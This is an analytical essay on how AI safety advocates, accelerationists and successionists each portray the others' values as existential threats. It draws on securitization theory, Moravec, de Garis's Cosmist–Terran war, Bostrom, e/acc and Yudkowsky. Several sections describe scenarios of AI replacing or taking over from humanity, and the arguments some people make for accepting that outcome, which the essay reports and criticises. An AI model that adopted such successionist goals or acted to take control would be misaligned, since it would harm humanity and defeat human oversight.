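# How AI Safety Advocates, Accelerationists and Successionists Call Each Other's Values an Existential Threat

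## The three camps and what it means to call a rival an existential threat

Many people who build or study artificial intelligence expect it to become superintelligent, meaning more capable than the brightest humans in every field. They disagree about what should happen then. Some think such a system could kill everyone and want to slow or stop the work. Others want it soon because of what it could cure and build. A third group would be content to see AI replace humanity. People in each group now call the other groups' values, as well as their plans, a danger to everything worth protecting.

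### The camps and their overlaps

*Safety advocates* believe that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, so governments or companies should constrain its development. Their best-known statement, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) calls the outlook behind it the "extinction doctrine". Some adherents estimate the probability of extinction. A departing Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%, according to Tom's Hardware (*More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, 2026).

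*Accelerationists* want developers to build AI as fast as possible. Many of them want humans to survive and benefit, and their main argument is about what people lose by waiting. In an October 2023 manifesto, the investor Marc Andreessen called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, the title of a 2026 opinion piece in The Daily Wire, is an everyday version of the complaint. The reasoning is different in one branch of the camp, effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, started with others in 2022. Verdon has argued that anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay "perpetually anchored to the human form".

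*Successionists* accept or welcome AI replacing humanity as the main force shaping the future, even if humans die out. The computer scientist Rich Sutton, a Turing Award winner, has said that "we should not resist succession". Asked about AI causing human extinction, he answered that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK".

Both men's remarks appear in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), which sorts successionists by motive. Some are total utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, whoever has it, and so might prefer a universe full of blissful AIs. The rest, whom the essay labels accelerationists, value intelligence, complexity and energy use. The label suits Verdon's remark but is too broad, because how fast AI should arrive and who should be in charge afterwards are separate questions. A cancer patient can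 want AI quickly because it might cure her, without wanting it to take over the planet.

The same person can also appear in more than one camp. Elon Musk signed an open letter in 2023 that called for a six-month halt to AI experiments. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system. Émile Torres, a longtime critic of Silicon Valley futurism, reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace the human species. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced AI systems, and has put the chance of catastrophe, including from misuse, at 10 to 25%. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage,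 both turbulent and inevitable".

A less famous but perhaps more telling case comes from *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), which recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He saw no alternative to humanity permanently losing power to a machine that he hoped would be kind. He did not prefer this outcome, but thought it "still much better" than the one he feared most, in which everyone dies. He shares the safety advocates' fear while doing the accelerationists' work, and he expects roughly the same future as the successionists.

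A person can also fear the wrong machines and still hope for posthuman descendants. According to *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts the risk of extinction above 95%, regards digital beings living in vast computer simulations as the ideal future. That summary is hostile, but the general point stands. Torres distinguishes a "coexistence view", in which ordinary humans live on beside posthumans, from a "replacement view", in which posthumans replace them.

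The camps are rough groupings. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, studied a different split, between researchers who worry about AI's present harms and those who worry about extinction. They found that the stereotypes overlapped and that people on each side disagreed with one another. They also warned that sorting people into exclusive groups is a known risk factor for destructive conflict.

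### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Political scientists have a theory about claims of this kind. In the late 1980s Ole Wæver, a scholar at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, began asking what makes a problem a *security* problem, and he answered that powerful people declare it to be one. His *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) compares saying "security" to making a bet or a promise, because saying the word is itself an act. By saying it, a state's representative claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

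Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed this into a full theory in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Politicians handle most public issues, if they notice them at all, through the normal rules of debate and law. *Securitization* is the process by which a few issues come to be handled outside those rules because enough people regard them as threats to survival. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, but governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

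The attempt to bring this about is a *securitizing move*, and it has five parts. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter in *Securitization Theory* analyzes Covid-19 as an example. President Emmanuel Macron's declaration in March 2020 that France was "at war" closely fits the five-part scheme.

| Part of the move | Covid-19 in France, March 2020 |
|---|---|
| Who speaks (the securitizing actor) | President Macron |
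| What faces the threat (the referent object) | French citizens and "the Nation's cohesion" |
| What poses the threat (the referent subject) | The virus |
| What exceptional measure the speaker wants | Restrictions without precedent in peacetime, such as lockdown |
| Who must accept the claim (the audience) | The French public |

Buzan and his co-authors call a claim of existential threat only a "securitizing move" until its audience accepts it. Audiences sometimes resist. During the pandemic, some politicians demanded more parliamentary scrutiny or less intrusion on personal freedom, and Sweden avoided the language of war in favour of softer rules and individual responsibility. It is unclear how much acceptance is enough. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, cites Britain in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win public support for invading Iraq but went ahead after winning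 Parliament's agreement.

*Securitisation and the function of functional actors* quotes the scholar Vuori, who argued in 2008 that people without official authority can also call something an existential threat to push decision-makers into acting, if they have enough social standing. Most speakers in the AI dispute have no such authority. Researchers, investors, essayists and company heads cannot declare an emergency, so they ask a government, an employer or the public to recognise one.

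The referent object can also be larger than a state. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum post that applies the theory to AI, uses "macrosecuritization" for threats to something as large as a civilisation or all of humanity. The camps defend different referent objects. Safety advocates mostly speak for humanity as a species, accelerationists tend to speak for living people whom AI might save, and successionists speak for the value of the far future, including minds that do not exist yet.

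By these standards, the 2023 extinction statement was mild. Its signatories named a technology as the threat and asked for it to be made a priority, but they did not mention emergency powers. Part of the audience took up the warning. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil note in *AI going rogue?* (2026) that a speech to the European Parliament echoed it, and that a year later Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, became chair of a working group on the European Commission's code of practice. Such working groups are a normal part of politics. Others reject the claim outright. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), calls it a story that the AI industry itself has imposed.

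*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* analyzed 25 statements by government agencies, technical bodies and the media. It found both talk of risk, which leads to prevention and regulation, and harsher talk of concrete adversaries, which makes extraordinary measures look legitimate. The camps move toward the harsher talk whenever they describe a group of people and their values as a threat to the future.

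None of this shows whether a threat is real. George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, and Macron told the French that a virus was dangerous. Both moves have the same five parts, but the facts supported only Macron's. Wæver and his colleagues distrust securitization because it narrows debate and strengthens whoever is in charge, but some critics reply that threats such as climate change are grave enough to justify it. *When Is Securitization Morally Required?*, a work of moral philosophy, gives a clearer example: a government under attack by ballistic missiles must shoot them down if it can, because it is too late for diplomacy. That duty depends on the evidence, and merely feeling threatened would not create it.

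A warning about AI, or about the people who build or obstruct it, could be correct and still do damage. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) counts impaired discussion among the routes to catastrophe, on the grounds that politicised debate makes people worse at judging the danger together.

### Four statements that people run together

When members of one camp call another camp a threat, they may mean any of the following:

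1. Your policy would have terrible results.
2. Your values are terrible.
3. You are a danger.
4. You must be kept from power.

Evidence can count for or against a claim about results without any judgment of character, since people with admirable aims often back disastrous policies. A claim about values concerns what someone would want even if everything went to plan, and it can be true of a person who will never affect anything. Calling someone a danger is also a claim about their means. A careless engineer with decent values and access to a powerful system may be more dangerous than a misanthrope with little influence.

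Only "you must be kept from power" is a demand for action against the rival. It calls for *exclusion*, which can mean barring an act, refusing someone a job, removing a political voice or withholding a share of resources. A listener can accept that a rival's policy is ruinous, his values vile and his position dangerous, and still oppose excluding him. She may think it is enough to outvote him or put safeguards on the AI, or she may trust nobody with the power to exclude. The demand therefore needs a separate argument that exclusion would work and that nothing milder would do.

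All four statements occur in *Suicidal Compassion*. The essay predicts that utilitarians might release AIs capable of taking control, with no guarantee that humans would survive. It says most people would find the utilitarian conclusion appalling. It calls utilitarian influence in AI companies a "severe insider threat", though it allows that perhaps none of the individuals it has in mind would endorse human extinction. It proposes that the US government "block the influence of utilitarian insider threats" once AI can do more of the research. AI Frontiers justifies this exclusion partly by arguing that the public rejects utilitarianism and that letting it guide AI would be "profoundly undemocratic". This argument is about who is entitled to decide rather than about danger, so it would apply to a harmless minority opinion as well as to a lethal one.

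Torres makes a smaller leap, from the results of someone's hopes to their values. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that the human species should die out, but still lists him among the "pro-extinctionists" because posthumans would supposedly have no use for ordinary humans and would not keep them around for long. That prediction may be right, but by using the label, Torres treats a predicted result of Amodei's hopes as something he hopes for.

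The statements are hard to keep apart in practice. If Wæver is right that naming a threat is itself an act, then saying "these people endanger our survival" to someone with the power to respond is already a request to do so. The sentence would work as a request in a letter to someone's employer, but not in a philosophy seminar.

### Two meanings of existential risk

The word "existential" also causes confusion, because "existential risk" can mean either the risk of human extinction or the risk of permanently losing most of the value the future could have held, whoever would have enjoyed it. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) traces the concept to the early 2000s and cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work. According to an essay in AI Frontiers, Bostrom's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes used "hx-risk" for threats to humans specifically and "x-risk" for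 threats to "earth-originating intelligent life", which includes AIs as well as humans. The essay treats this distinction as a way of playing down extinction. Whatever the motive, the distinction is needed, because either loss can occur without the other.

If humanity vanished and flourishing AIs spread across the galaxy, nothing could be worse in human terms, but a total utilitarian might see almost no loss. Even if every human lives, most of what the future could have been may be gone if one set of rulers or values takes control and can never be replaced, a state known as *lock-in*.

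Permanent disempowerment doesn't fit neatly into either category. Amadori and colleagues group it with extinction because they consider it similar in scale and equally irreversible. The lab employee whom Teslo met carefully distinguished it from extinction and thought it far better.

A safety advocate and a successionist can therefore both use the term correctly when they call each other's preferred future an existential catastrophe. The safety advocate means that humans would be gone, while the successionist means that minds capable of better lives than ours would never exist or never be free to live them. Research on how AI systems behave could show a good deal about how likely either loss is, but not which would be worse.

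## 1988 to 2014: early predictions of a conflict over replacing humanity

The dispute predates the companies now building AI. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have taken its place.

### Moravec's mechanical heirs

People inherit their bodies through DNA and nearly everything else through culture, by which Moravec meant information stored outside human genes, in brains, libraries and computers. Culture changes much faster than DNA, but it still depends on humans. Once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without us. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" and wrote that human DNA would be "out of a job".

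Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, also expected a supercomputer to match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer to do so in forty. He started from the retina, the part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. It sends the brain about ten million results a second, and a computer of the time needed at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. He guessed that the whole brain does 10,000 times as much, or ten trillion instructions a second. He based his dates on the price of computing, which had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. Supercomputers passed ten trillion instructions a second in the early 2000s, ahead of his schedule.

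The prospect didn't bother Moravec, mostly because he saw the machines as family. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of the sequel, he describes them as "ourselves in more potent form" and as humanity's best hope for a long future. He thought humans should act like good parents, giving the machines every advantage and eventually stepping aside. He also doubted that anyone could prevent machines from replacing humans, because each improvement in robots would reward whoever made or bought them. In the meantime, "tame" superintelligences could keep humans in a comfortable retirement.

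Moravec himself hoped to join the machines rather than spend eternity in retirement, listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. He imagined a robot surgeon that simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time and removes the original tissue as it goes, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer.

In *Superhumanism*, a profile that Wired published in 1995, the journalist Charles Platt asked Moravec about people who did not want this kind of progress. "They'll get used to it," Moravec replied. He said that nobody would force the machines on anyone, since customers would choose first a cleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems conscious.

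That answer deals with people who buy robots, but buying a robot that cleans the bathroom does not mean agreeing to the takeover in Moravec's own story. In that story, a robot-run company goes bankrupt and abandons its research division in space. Its unsupervised machines compete, evolve, use up the matter around them and expand towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

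The same story weakens his comparison with children. He expected the machines to keep many human priorities because people would write their first programs. But he also thought the future belonged to "wild" machines shaped by years of competition. In that competition, a machine whose fondness for its makers put it at a disadvantage could lose to a machine without that fondness.

Joseph Weizenbaum, an emeritus computer scientist at MIT, told people that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. *No Loyalty to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a friendlier review in The New Yorker, argued that death shapes human life so much that a mind which cannot die may no longer be human. People who moved into machines might therefore bring about the extinction they hoped to escape. Moravec told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means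 the extinction of its parents.

### De Garis's two sides

Hugo de Garis (2001) predicted in *The Artilect War* that the unwilling would fight, whereas Moravec had expected them to adapt. De Garis, an Australian whose job was designing artificial brains, first raised the issue in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, which he wrote in 1989. The 2001 text was a draft of the book he published in 2005, and he condensed the argument into a conference paper a few years later.

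An "artilect", short for artificial intellect, is a machine of godlike intelligence. In the conference version of *The Artilect War*, de Garis estimated that the human brain performs 10¹⁶ bit operations a second and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could perform 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times more. He thought such storage would be possible by about 2020. No such device exists, and he conceded that raw speed would not produce intelligence without a better understanding of the brain. His political argument depends only on machines being far more intelligent than people, not on how they work.

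He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. *Cosmists* want to build them. They see humans as one primitive species on one small planet and would find it a "cosmic tragedy" if evolution stopped with humans. *Terrans* want to keep humans in charge. They point out that artilects might come to regard people as people regard mosquitoes. Nobody can rule this out beforehand, they say, because engineers will evolve such complex machines by trial and error rather than design them.

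Each side therefore sees the other's victory as the worst outcome imaginable. De Garis has the Terrans call the Cosmists "speciecidal monsters", worse than Hitler or Stalin, because everyone's grandchildren may die if the Cosmists win. The Cosmists call the Terrans "deicidal monsters" for wanting to stop godlike artilects from ever existing. To a Cosmist, one artilect is worth a trillion trillion people. De Garis compares the Terrans to an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger, which makes the bacteria safer but prevents Beethoven from ever existing.

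As he defines them, though, Cosmists accept a risk that humans will die but do not want it to happen. Calling a Cosmist a "monster" condemns them for wanting those deaths rather than for taking the risk, and much of the hatred in the book depends on that shift.

De Garis called himself a Cosmist in private and a Terran in public. The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz, and he was horrified that history might remember him as the "father of gigadeath", his word for deaths in the billions. He kept building artificial brains anyway, because he thought dangerous ones were decades away. He wrote the book so that humanity could stop the Cosmists in time if most people wanted to.

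### The steps to war

De Garis offers his scenario as one possible route:

1. Household robots become cleverer every year, and their owners grow uneasy. Then something terrible happens, such as a robot poisoning the family it serves.
2. The public demands a limit on machine intelligence, and the United Nations tries to impose one. Countries that live off the industry hold out for a while, but eventually every government turns Terran.
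3. Universities dismiss known Cosmists, police spy on them at home, and fanatics assassinate some.
4. A few hundred Cosmists set up a secret colony on an asteroid, perhaps posing as miners, where they work on artilects and on weapons.
5. The Terrans find out and threaten to destroy the colony. The colony threatens Earth in return, and one side attacks.

The conference paper describes a shorter route to war, in which Terrans seize a world government and start killing Cosmists by the million, but the Cosmists are armed and ready.

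De Garis got the death toll by extending a graph of deaths in past wars. He put the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. His arithmetic works, since the toll rose 50- to 100-fold in the 130 years to 1945, and a second rise of that size would give between 2.5 and 10 billion by 2075. But the graph rests on three wars that he picked, and no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War. At best, his figure is an estimate of how many people a huge war would kill if there were one.

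De Garis's evidence that people would divide bitterly is also thin. He asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk. He expected about 10% to say yes, but usually 40 to 60% did. People who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not a representative sample, and a show of hands doesn't commit them to anything. Torres, who asked in October 2026 whether an AI takeover would provoke a war, wrote that approximately 8.3 billion people, roughly the world's population, do not want a takeover. That figure was rhetoric rather than a survey result, but de Garis himself thought that fear would eventually make most people Terrans.

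### Must either side strike first?

Before artilects exist, the Terrans can defeat the people who want to build them, but afterwards they would face something much cleverer than themselves. De Garis concludes that the Terrans must attack before artilects are built. This is the best part of his argument, and it shows why his comparison with the Cold War is a poor one, because neither superpower expected the other to gain godlike power by a particular date.

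The Cosmists have no such deadline. They want time and privacy, and they keep weapons to deter an attack. They would have reason to strike first only if they expected an attack they could not survive, but de Garis puts them in the asteroid belt so that they can see missiles coming and escape to other asteroids prepared in advance. Because they can survive a first strike, they can wait for one, and almost all the pressure to start the war falls on their opponents.

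Even for the Terrans, the case for war is weaker than it looks. They justify killing "a few million" Cosmists to save billions of people, but once the colony has its weapons, the war would kill billions too. Suppose a war killed half of humanity and stopped artilects permanently. If only people now alive count, the war would be worth fighting only if artilects were otherwise more than 50% likely to kill everyone. De Garis never gives a probability. He also expects new Cosmists to try again every few decades until they succeed. If he is right, the war would only delay artilects.

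Inspection could remove the deadline if it let Terrans verify that nobody was building anything above the limit. De Garis worries that people might one day build artilects in their basements, where only a police state could find them. But he also says a colony is necessary because individuals probably could not get the equipment. If building an artilect takes an organization, inspectors could look for that organization.

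De Garis's prediction also depends on progress being fast enough to cause panic but slow enough to leave decades for politics. He admits that if machines surpassed human intelligence in seconds, the debate would become irrelevant, since nobody would have time to form a party or fight a war.

### Whether the Cyborgists change the result

His third group want to become artilects by adding parts to their brains. He calls them Cyborgs, and Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them Cyborgists. Some of them hope this will prevent the war, because if everyone gradually becomes an artilect, there will be no one left to exterminate.

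De Garis calls this naive, because people will not all change at the same speed and many will refuse to change at all. He also thinks there can be no halfway stage. By his figures, if a person had a few cubic centimetres of artificial brain added, the human part would contribute only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total computing. He imagines a mother who has the material put into her newborn baby. A Terran would think she had killed the child, even though it looked the same. He therefore thinks cyborgs would make Terrans more frightened, since anyone in the street might be one, and would bring the first strike closer.

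De Garis is right that the Cyborgists could not guarantee peace, but he assumes that the earliest implants would already make someone a god. If they only improved a person's memory a little, there would be no obvious point at which to start a war, and many Terrans would have modified friends and children. Unlike the most committed Cosmists, Cyborgists want to be around to enjoy the future, so they also have a reason to fear artilects. De Garis groups them with the Cosmists, but on safety they could as easily side with the Terrans.

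Other futurists imagined much the same future without a war. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that Moravec also placed the machines in space and the humans on Earth, and expected this arrangement to be stable for a time, with the machines leaving Earth alone. De Garis's Cosmists could arm themselves in space, but the distance could also leave both sides with less to fight about.

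### Bostrom's price for a second's delay

Unlike either man, Bostrom (2003) tried to calculate, in *Astronomical Waste*, what would be lost if the Cosmists' future never came. He observed that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilization could use to support happy lives. He then estimated how many such lives the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, could hold. He made one estimate for simulated human minds running on computers around the stars and another for biological people.

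| | Simulated minds | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| What each star can support | 10⁴² operations a second, at 10¹⁷ per mind | 10¹⁰ people |
| Lives at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Potential lives lost per second of delay | About 10²⁹ | More than 10¹³ |

The last row assumes a life lasts about a century, or roughly 3.2 billion seconds. Dividing by that gives 3 × 10²⁸ simulated lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. It also gives 32 trillion biological lives a second, so his "over ten trillion" is correct. The rounding doesn't affect his argument, which he says depends only on the numbers being huge.

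Bostrom explains why it would be wrong to conclude that everything should be built as fast as possible. He acknowledges that his paper seems to support that conclusion up to this point, because speeding up technology by one second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save.

A delay loses only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilization could use them for one billion, one percentage point of extra risk would mean losing, on average, 1% of that time, or 10 million years' worth of lives. Bostrom therefore claimed that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of "over 10 million years". By the same calculation, a ten-year pause would lose a hundred-millionth of the future, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. He concluded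 that a utilitarian's first four priorities should all be to reduce existential risk.

Both arguments assume that the future is vast. Caution is the better choice only if the delay makes the world safer and eventually ends, because a delay of years or decades then matters less than a permanent catastrophe. A permanent Terran ban would itself count as an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's broad sense. In a passage that Torres quotes, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly wrote in 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI for good would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

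Both sides in de Garis's war could therefore use these numbers. A Terran who counts future people no longer needs a 50% chance of extermination to justify killing half of humanity, since a tiny reduction in the risk would outweigh four billion deaths. A Cosmist could make the same argument for breaking a permanent ban. Bostrom does not propose such killing, and his rule would weigh heavily against a war on that scale because it might itself cause human extinction. But when the number of future lives is this large, weighing lives against each other can justify almost any sacrifice unless a separate moral principle forbids it.

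Bostrom also considered the view that we should care about people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that lives that never begin are no loss. On this view, extinction in 2003 would have deprived six billion people of perhaps 40 years of life each, on average. That is terrible, but comparable to poverty and disease, so preventing it would not override everything else. Faster progress also matters, because advanced technology might arrive in time to stop people now alive from ageing and let them live to enjoy that immense future. Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%. Anyone who holds this view has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying with everyone else in a catastrophe.

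## 2015 to mid-2023: the charge of speciesism, the start of e/acc and the call to shut AI down

De Garis expected Cosmists and Terrans to start insulting each other some decades into this century. Google co-founder Larry Page called his friend Elon Musk a "speciesist" much sooner than that, reportedly at a birthday party. The word means someone who gives a being's interests less weight only because of its species.

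### What Page said to Musk

In April 2026, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk called that insane. Page then called him a speciesist for caring more about humans than about AI, according to Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026).

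Musk had a reason to make the quarrel sound important. He was accusing OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015, of betraying its charitable purpose, and he told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports the other side's explanation that this was "sour grapes" after Musk lost a power struggle. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that Musk also acknowledged in court that his own AI company is a for-profit. But Walter Isaacson had already told a version of the story in his 2023 biography of Musk, so Musk didn't invent it for the trial.

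Isaacson dated Musk's argument with Page to Musk's birthday party in 2013, according to Fortune (2023). *Should The Future Be Human?* (Alexander, 2024) quotes a Business Insider report that dates it to Musk's 44th birthday, in 2015. Before Google bought the AI lab DeepMind in 2014, Musk urged its co-founder Demis Hassabis not to sell, saying "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry." If the argument happened in 2015, Musk was already trying to keep Page away from advanced AI before Page insulted him. The two may also have had the same argument more than once.

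None of these accounts includes Page's own version. One press report says he predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would then compete, which is very different from being indifferent to everyone's death. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* says Page "reportedly" dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense". Torres, in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, quotes him as calling digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but those words come from a book by the physicist Max Tegmark. Page probably did welcome digital successors, but the claim that he would have accepted human extinction rests mostly on Musk's word.

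If Musk's account is accurate, the charge of speciesism was unfair. He was asking about AI killing everyone, and a person can object to being killed without ranking species. Alexander imagines a fleet of conscious aliens, more advanced than we are, coming to exterminate humanity, and he bets that even Page would fight them. Nobody would call Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. Alexander bases the objection on rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not take over by force.

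The word "speciesist" would fit someone who knew that an AI could suffer and ignored this because it was made of silicon. It makes no sense to call someone speciesist for disregarding a machine that feels nothing, since such a machine has no interests to discount.

### e/acc's argument from physics

Around 1 June 2022, one of a group of friends posted on Twitter that he had "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme. They called it effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a play on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, to which many safety advocates belong. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that the founders thought a monoculture had taken over the tech world. Several early readers replied by asking what e/acc was.

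An answer came on 10 July from Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, and a co-author. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Life began when matter rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings and use it to persist and make copies of itself. They call this "dissipative adaptation" and credit the physicist Jeremy England.
2. Matter of this kind turns usable energy into entropy, which roughly means energy too spread out to do any more work. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter does more of this.
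3. More copies use more energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
4. Intelligence is a faster version of it, because a mind can find new resources without waiting for its descendants to evolve.
5. Companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, which makes capitalism a form of intelligence too.
6. People should help the process along by leaving markets free and by building minds that can spread to the stars.

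They call this following the "will of the universe".

The claim about favoured futures goes further than the physics supports. It draws on a theorem that if a process gives off waste energy equal to *w* times the typical thermal energy at that temperature, it is e^*w* times as likely to run forwards as backwards. When *w* is ten, that is about 22,000 times. So wasteful changes are hard to undo, but the most wasteful of several possible changes won't necessarily happen, because that also depends on how easily each one starts. Diamonds, for example, would give off energy by turning into graphite, but at room temperature they effectively never do.

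Using up energy doesn't require intelligence either. A wildfire gets through the energy stored in a forest far faster than the animals living there.

Even if the physics were right, the "will of the universe" would be a prediction, and nobody has a duty to make a prediction come true. A reader's comment under the *Notes* describes a doctor who won't treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. His explanation of the nitrogen cycle could be correct and still give her no reason to forgo treatment. Torres similarly distinguishes the belief that the future will be digital, which Torres thinks nearly everyone in Silicon Valley holds, from the belief that it should be.

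It is also odd to help a law of nature along. If the tendency is as strong as Jezos and bayeslord think, it will continue without their help. If people can stop it, then doing so, even through a worldwide ban on AI, is as consistent with the laws of thermodynamics as running a data centre.

Jezos and bayeslord's real moral premise appears near the end, where they discuss what to do "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe". Someone can hold that value without relying on any physics. But it doesn't by itself justify acceleration, since Bostrom's case for accepting long delays also assumed an enormous future. To justify full speed, they need to show that going faster is no more dangerous, or that attempts at control would be worse.

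Accelerationists argue that no regulator can steer a civilization, because civilizations are too chaotic and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. They also cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. They conclude that regulation reduces variation, so a regulated society adapts more slowly and eventually loses to one that experiments.

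Fisher's theorem would be a decent argument for letting many companies try many products. But selection works by discarding failures while the rest of the population survives, so it doesn't protect against a failure that kills the whole population at once. Whether AI could fail that way is the main factual disagreement between e/acc and the safety advocates, and the theorem can't settle it.

### Whether e/acc wants humans gone

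The *Notes* state that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter whether a mind is made of flesh. An e/acc website that Alexander quotes put it more bluntly: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." When a LessWrong post, *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, criticised Verdon, one commenter complained that its treatment of his actual views lacked curiosity, then quoted the passage about no allegiance to biology.

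Jezos and bayeslord had replies for "AGI alarmists" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can). One is that insisting on the human form will someday look like believing that the sun goes round the Earth. Another is that if every species among our ancestors had feared its own offshoots, we would not exist. De Garis's Cosmists had said much the same about bacteria. The argument about our ancestors is true, but it is easy for us to approve of a process that produced us, and *Homo erectus* did not benefit from it.

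They also say there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines with no inner experience, because conscious minds would outcompete them. They base this on a guess that consciousness appears once intelligence grows large enough. If they are wrong, their future could contain a great deal of intelligence but no conscious beings to enjoy it. Alexander worries that only a few ways of processing information may be conscious, in which case the winner might be an unconscious machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips.

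Finally, they reply that keeping humanity in its present state forever would be "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Few safety advocates want to do this, though a permanent ban on superintelligence would come closer to it than a pause would.

None of this amounts to a denial or to a call for anyone to die. Jezos and bayeslord say that only "parts of e/acc" consider themselves post-humanist. *The No-Human Future* (2026) describes tech accelerationists as people who dream of lifting humanity towards something close to paradise. The charge that "e/acc wants humans gone" is therefore too strong. It is fairer to say that the movement's founding text doesn't guarantee humans a place in the future it celebrates.

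### Yudkowsky's call to shut it all down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for some twenty years, refused to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He explained in a TIME essay that it asked for too little.

He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He argued that nobody knew how to make an AI care about people, and that one that didn't care would have other uses for the atoms we are made of. He compared humans fighting it to the eleventh century fighting the twenty-first. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he expected nobody to survive this one. He thought that making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, so six months would not help.

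He wanted governments to stop all large training runs, indefinitely and worldwide, with no exceptions for their own militaries. They would shut down the big computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold and keep lowering the limit on computing power as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

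This was a securitizing move, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that the means he proposed were abnormal. In notes added over the next two days, he called his proposal "extraordinary" and conceded that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them, but he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

Yudkowsky did not cast anyone as a villain, however. He mocked Microsoft's chief executive for boasting about making Google "dance", but he described AI researchers as people who were themselves afraid and carried on because others would continue without them. His ban would have applied to the American government as well as its rivals. The charge of speciesism does not fit him either. He wrote in the same essay that conscious digital minds ought to have rights, and Torres quotes him saying of AI successors, "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better."

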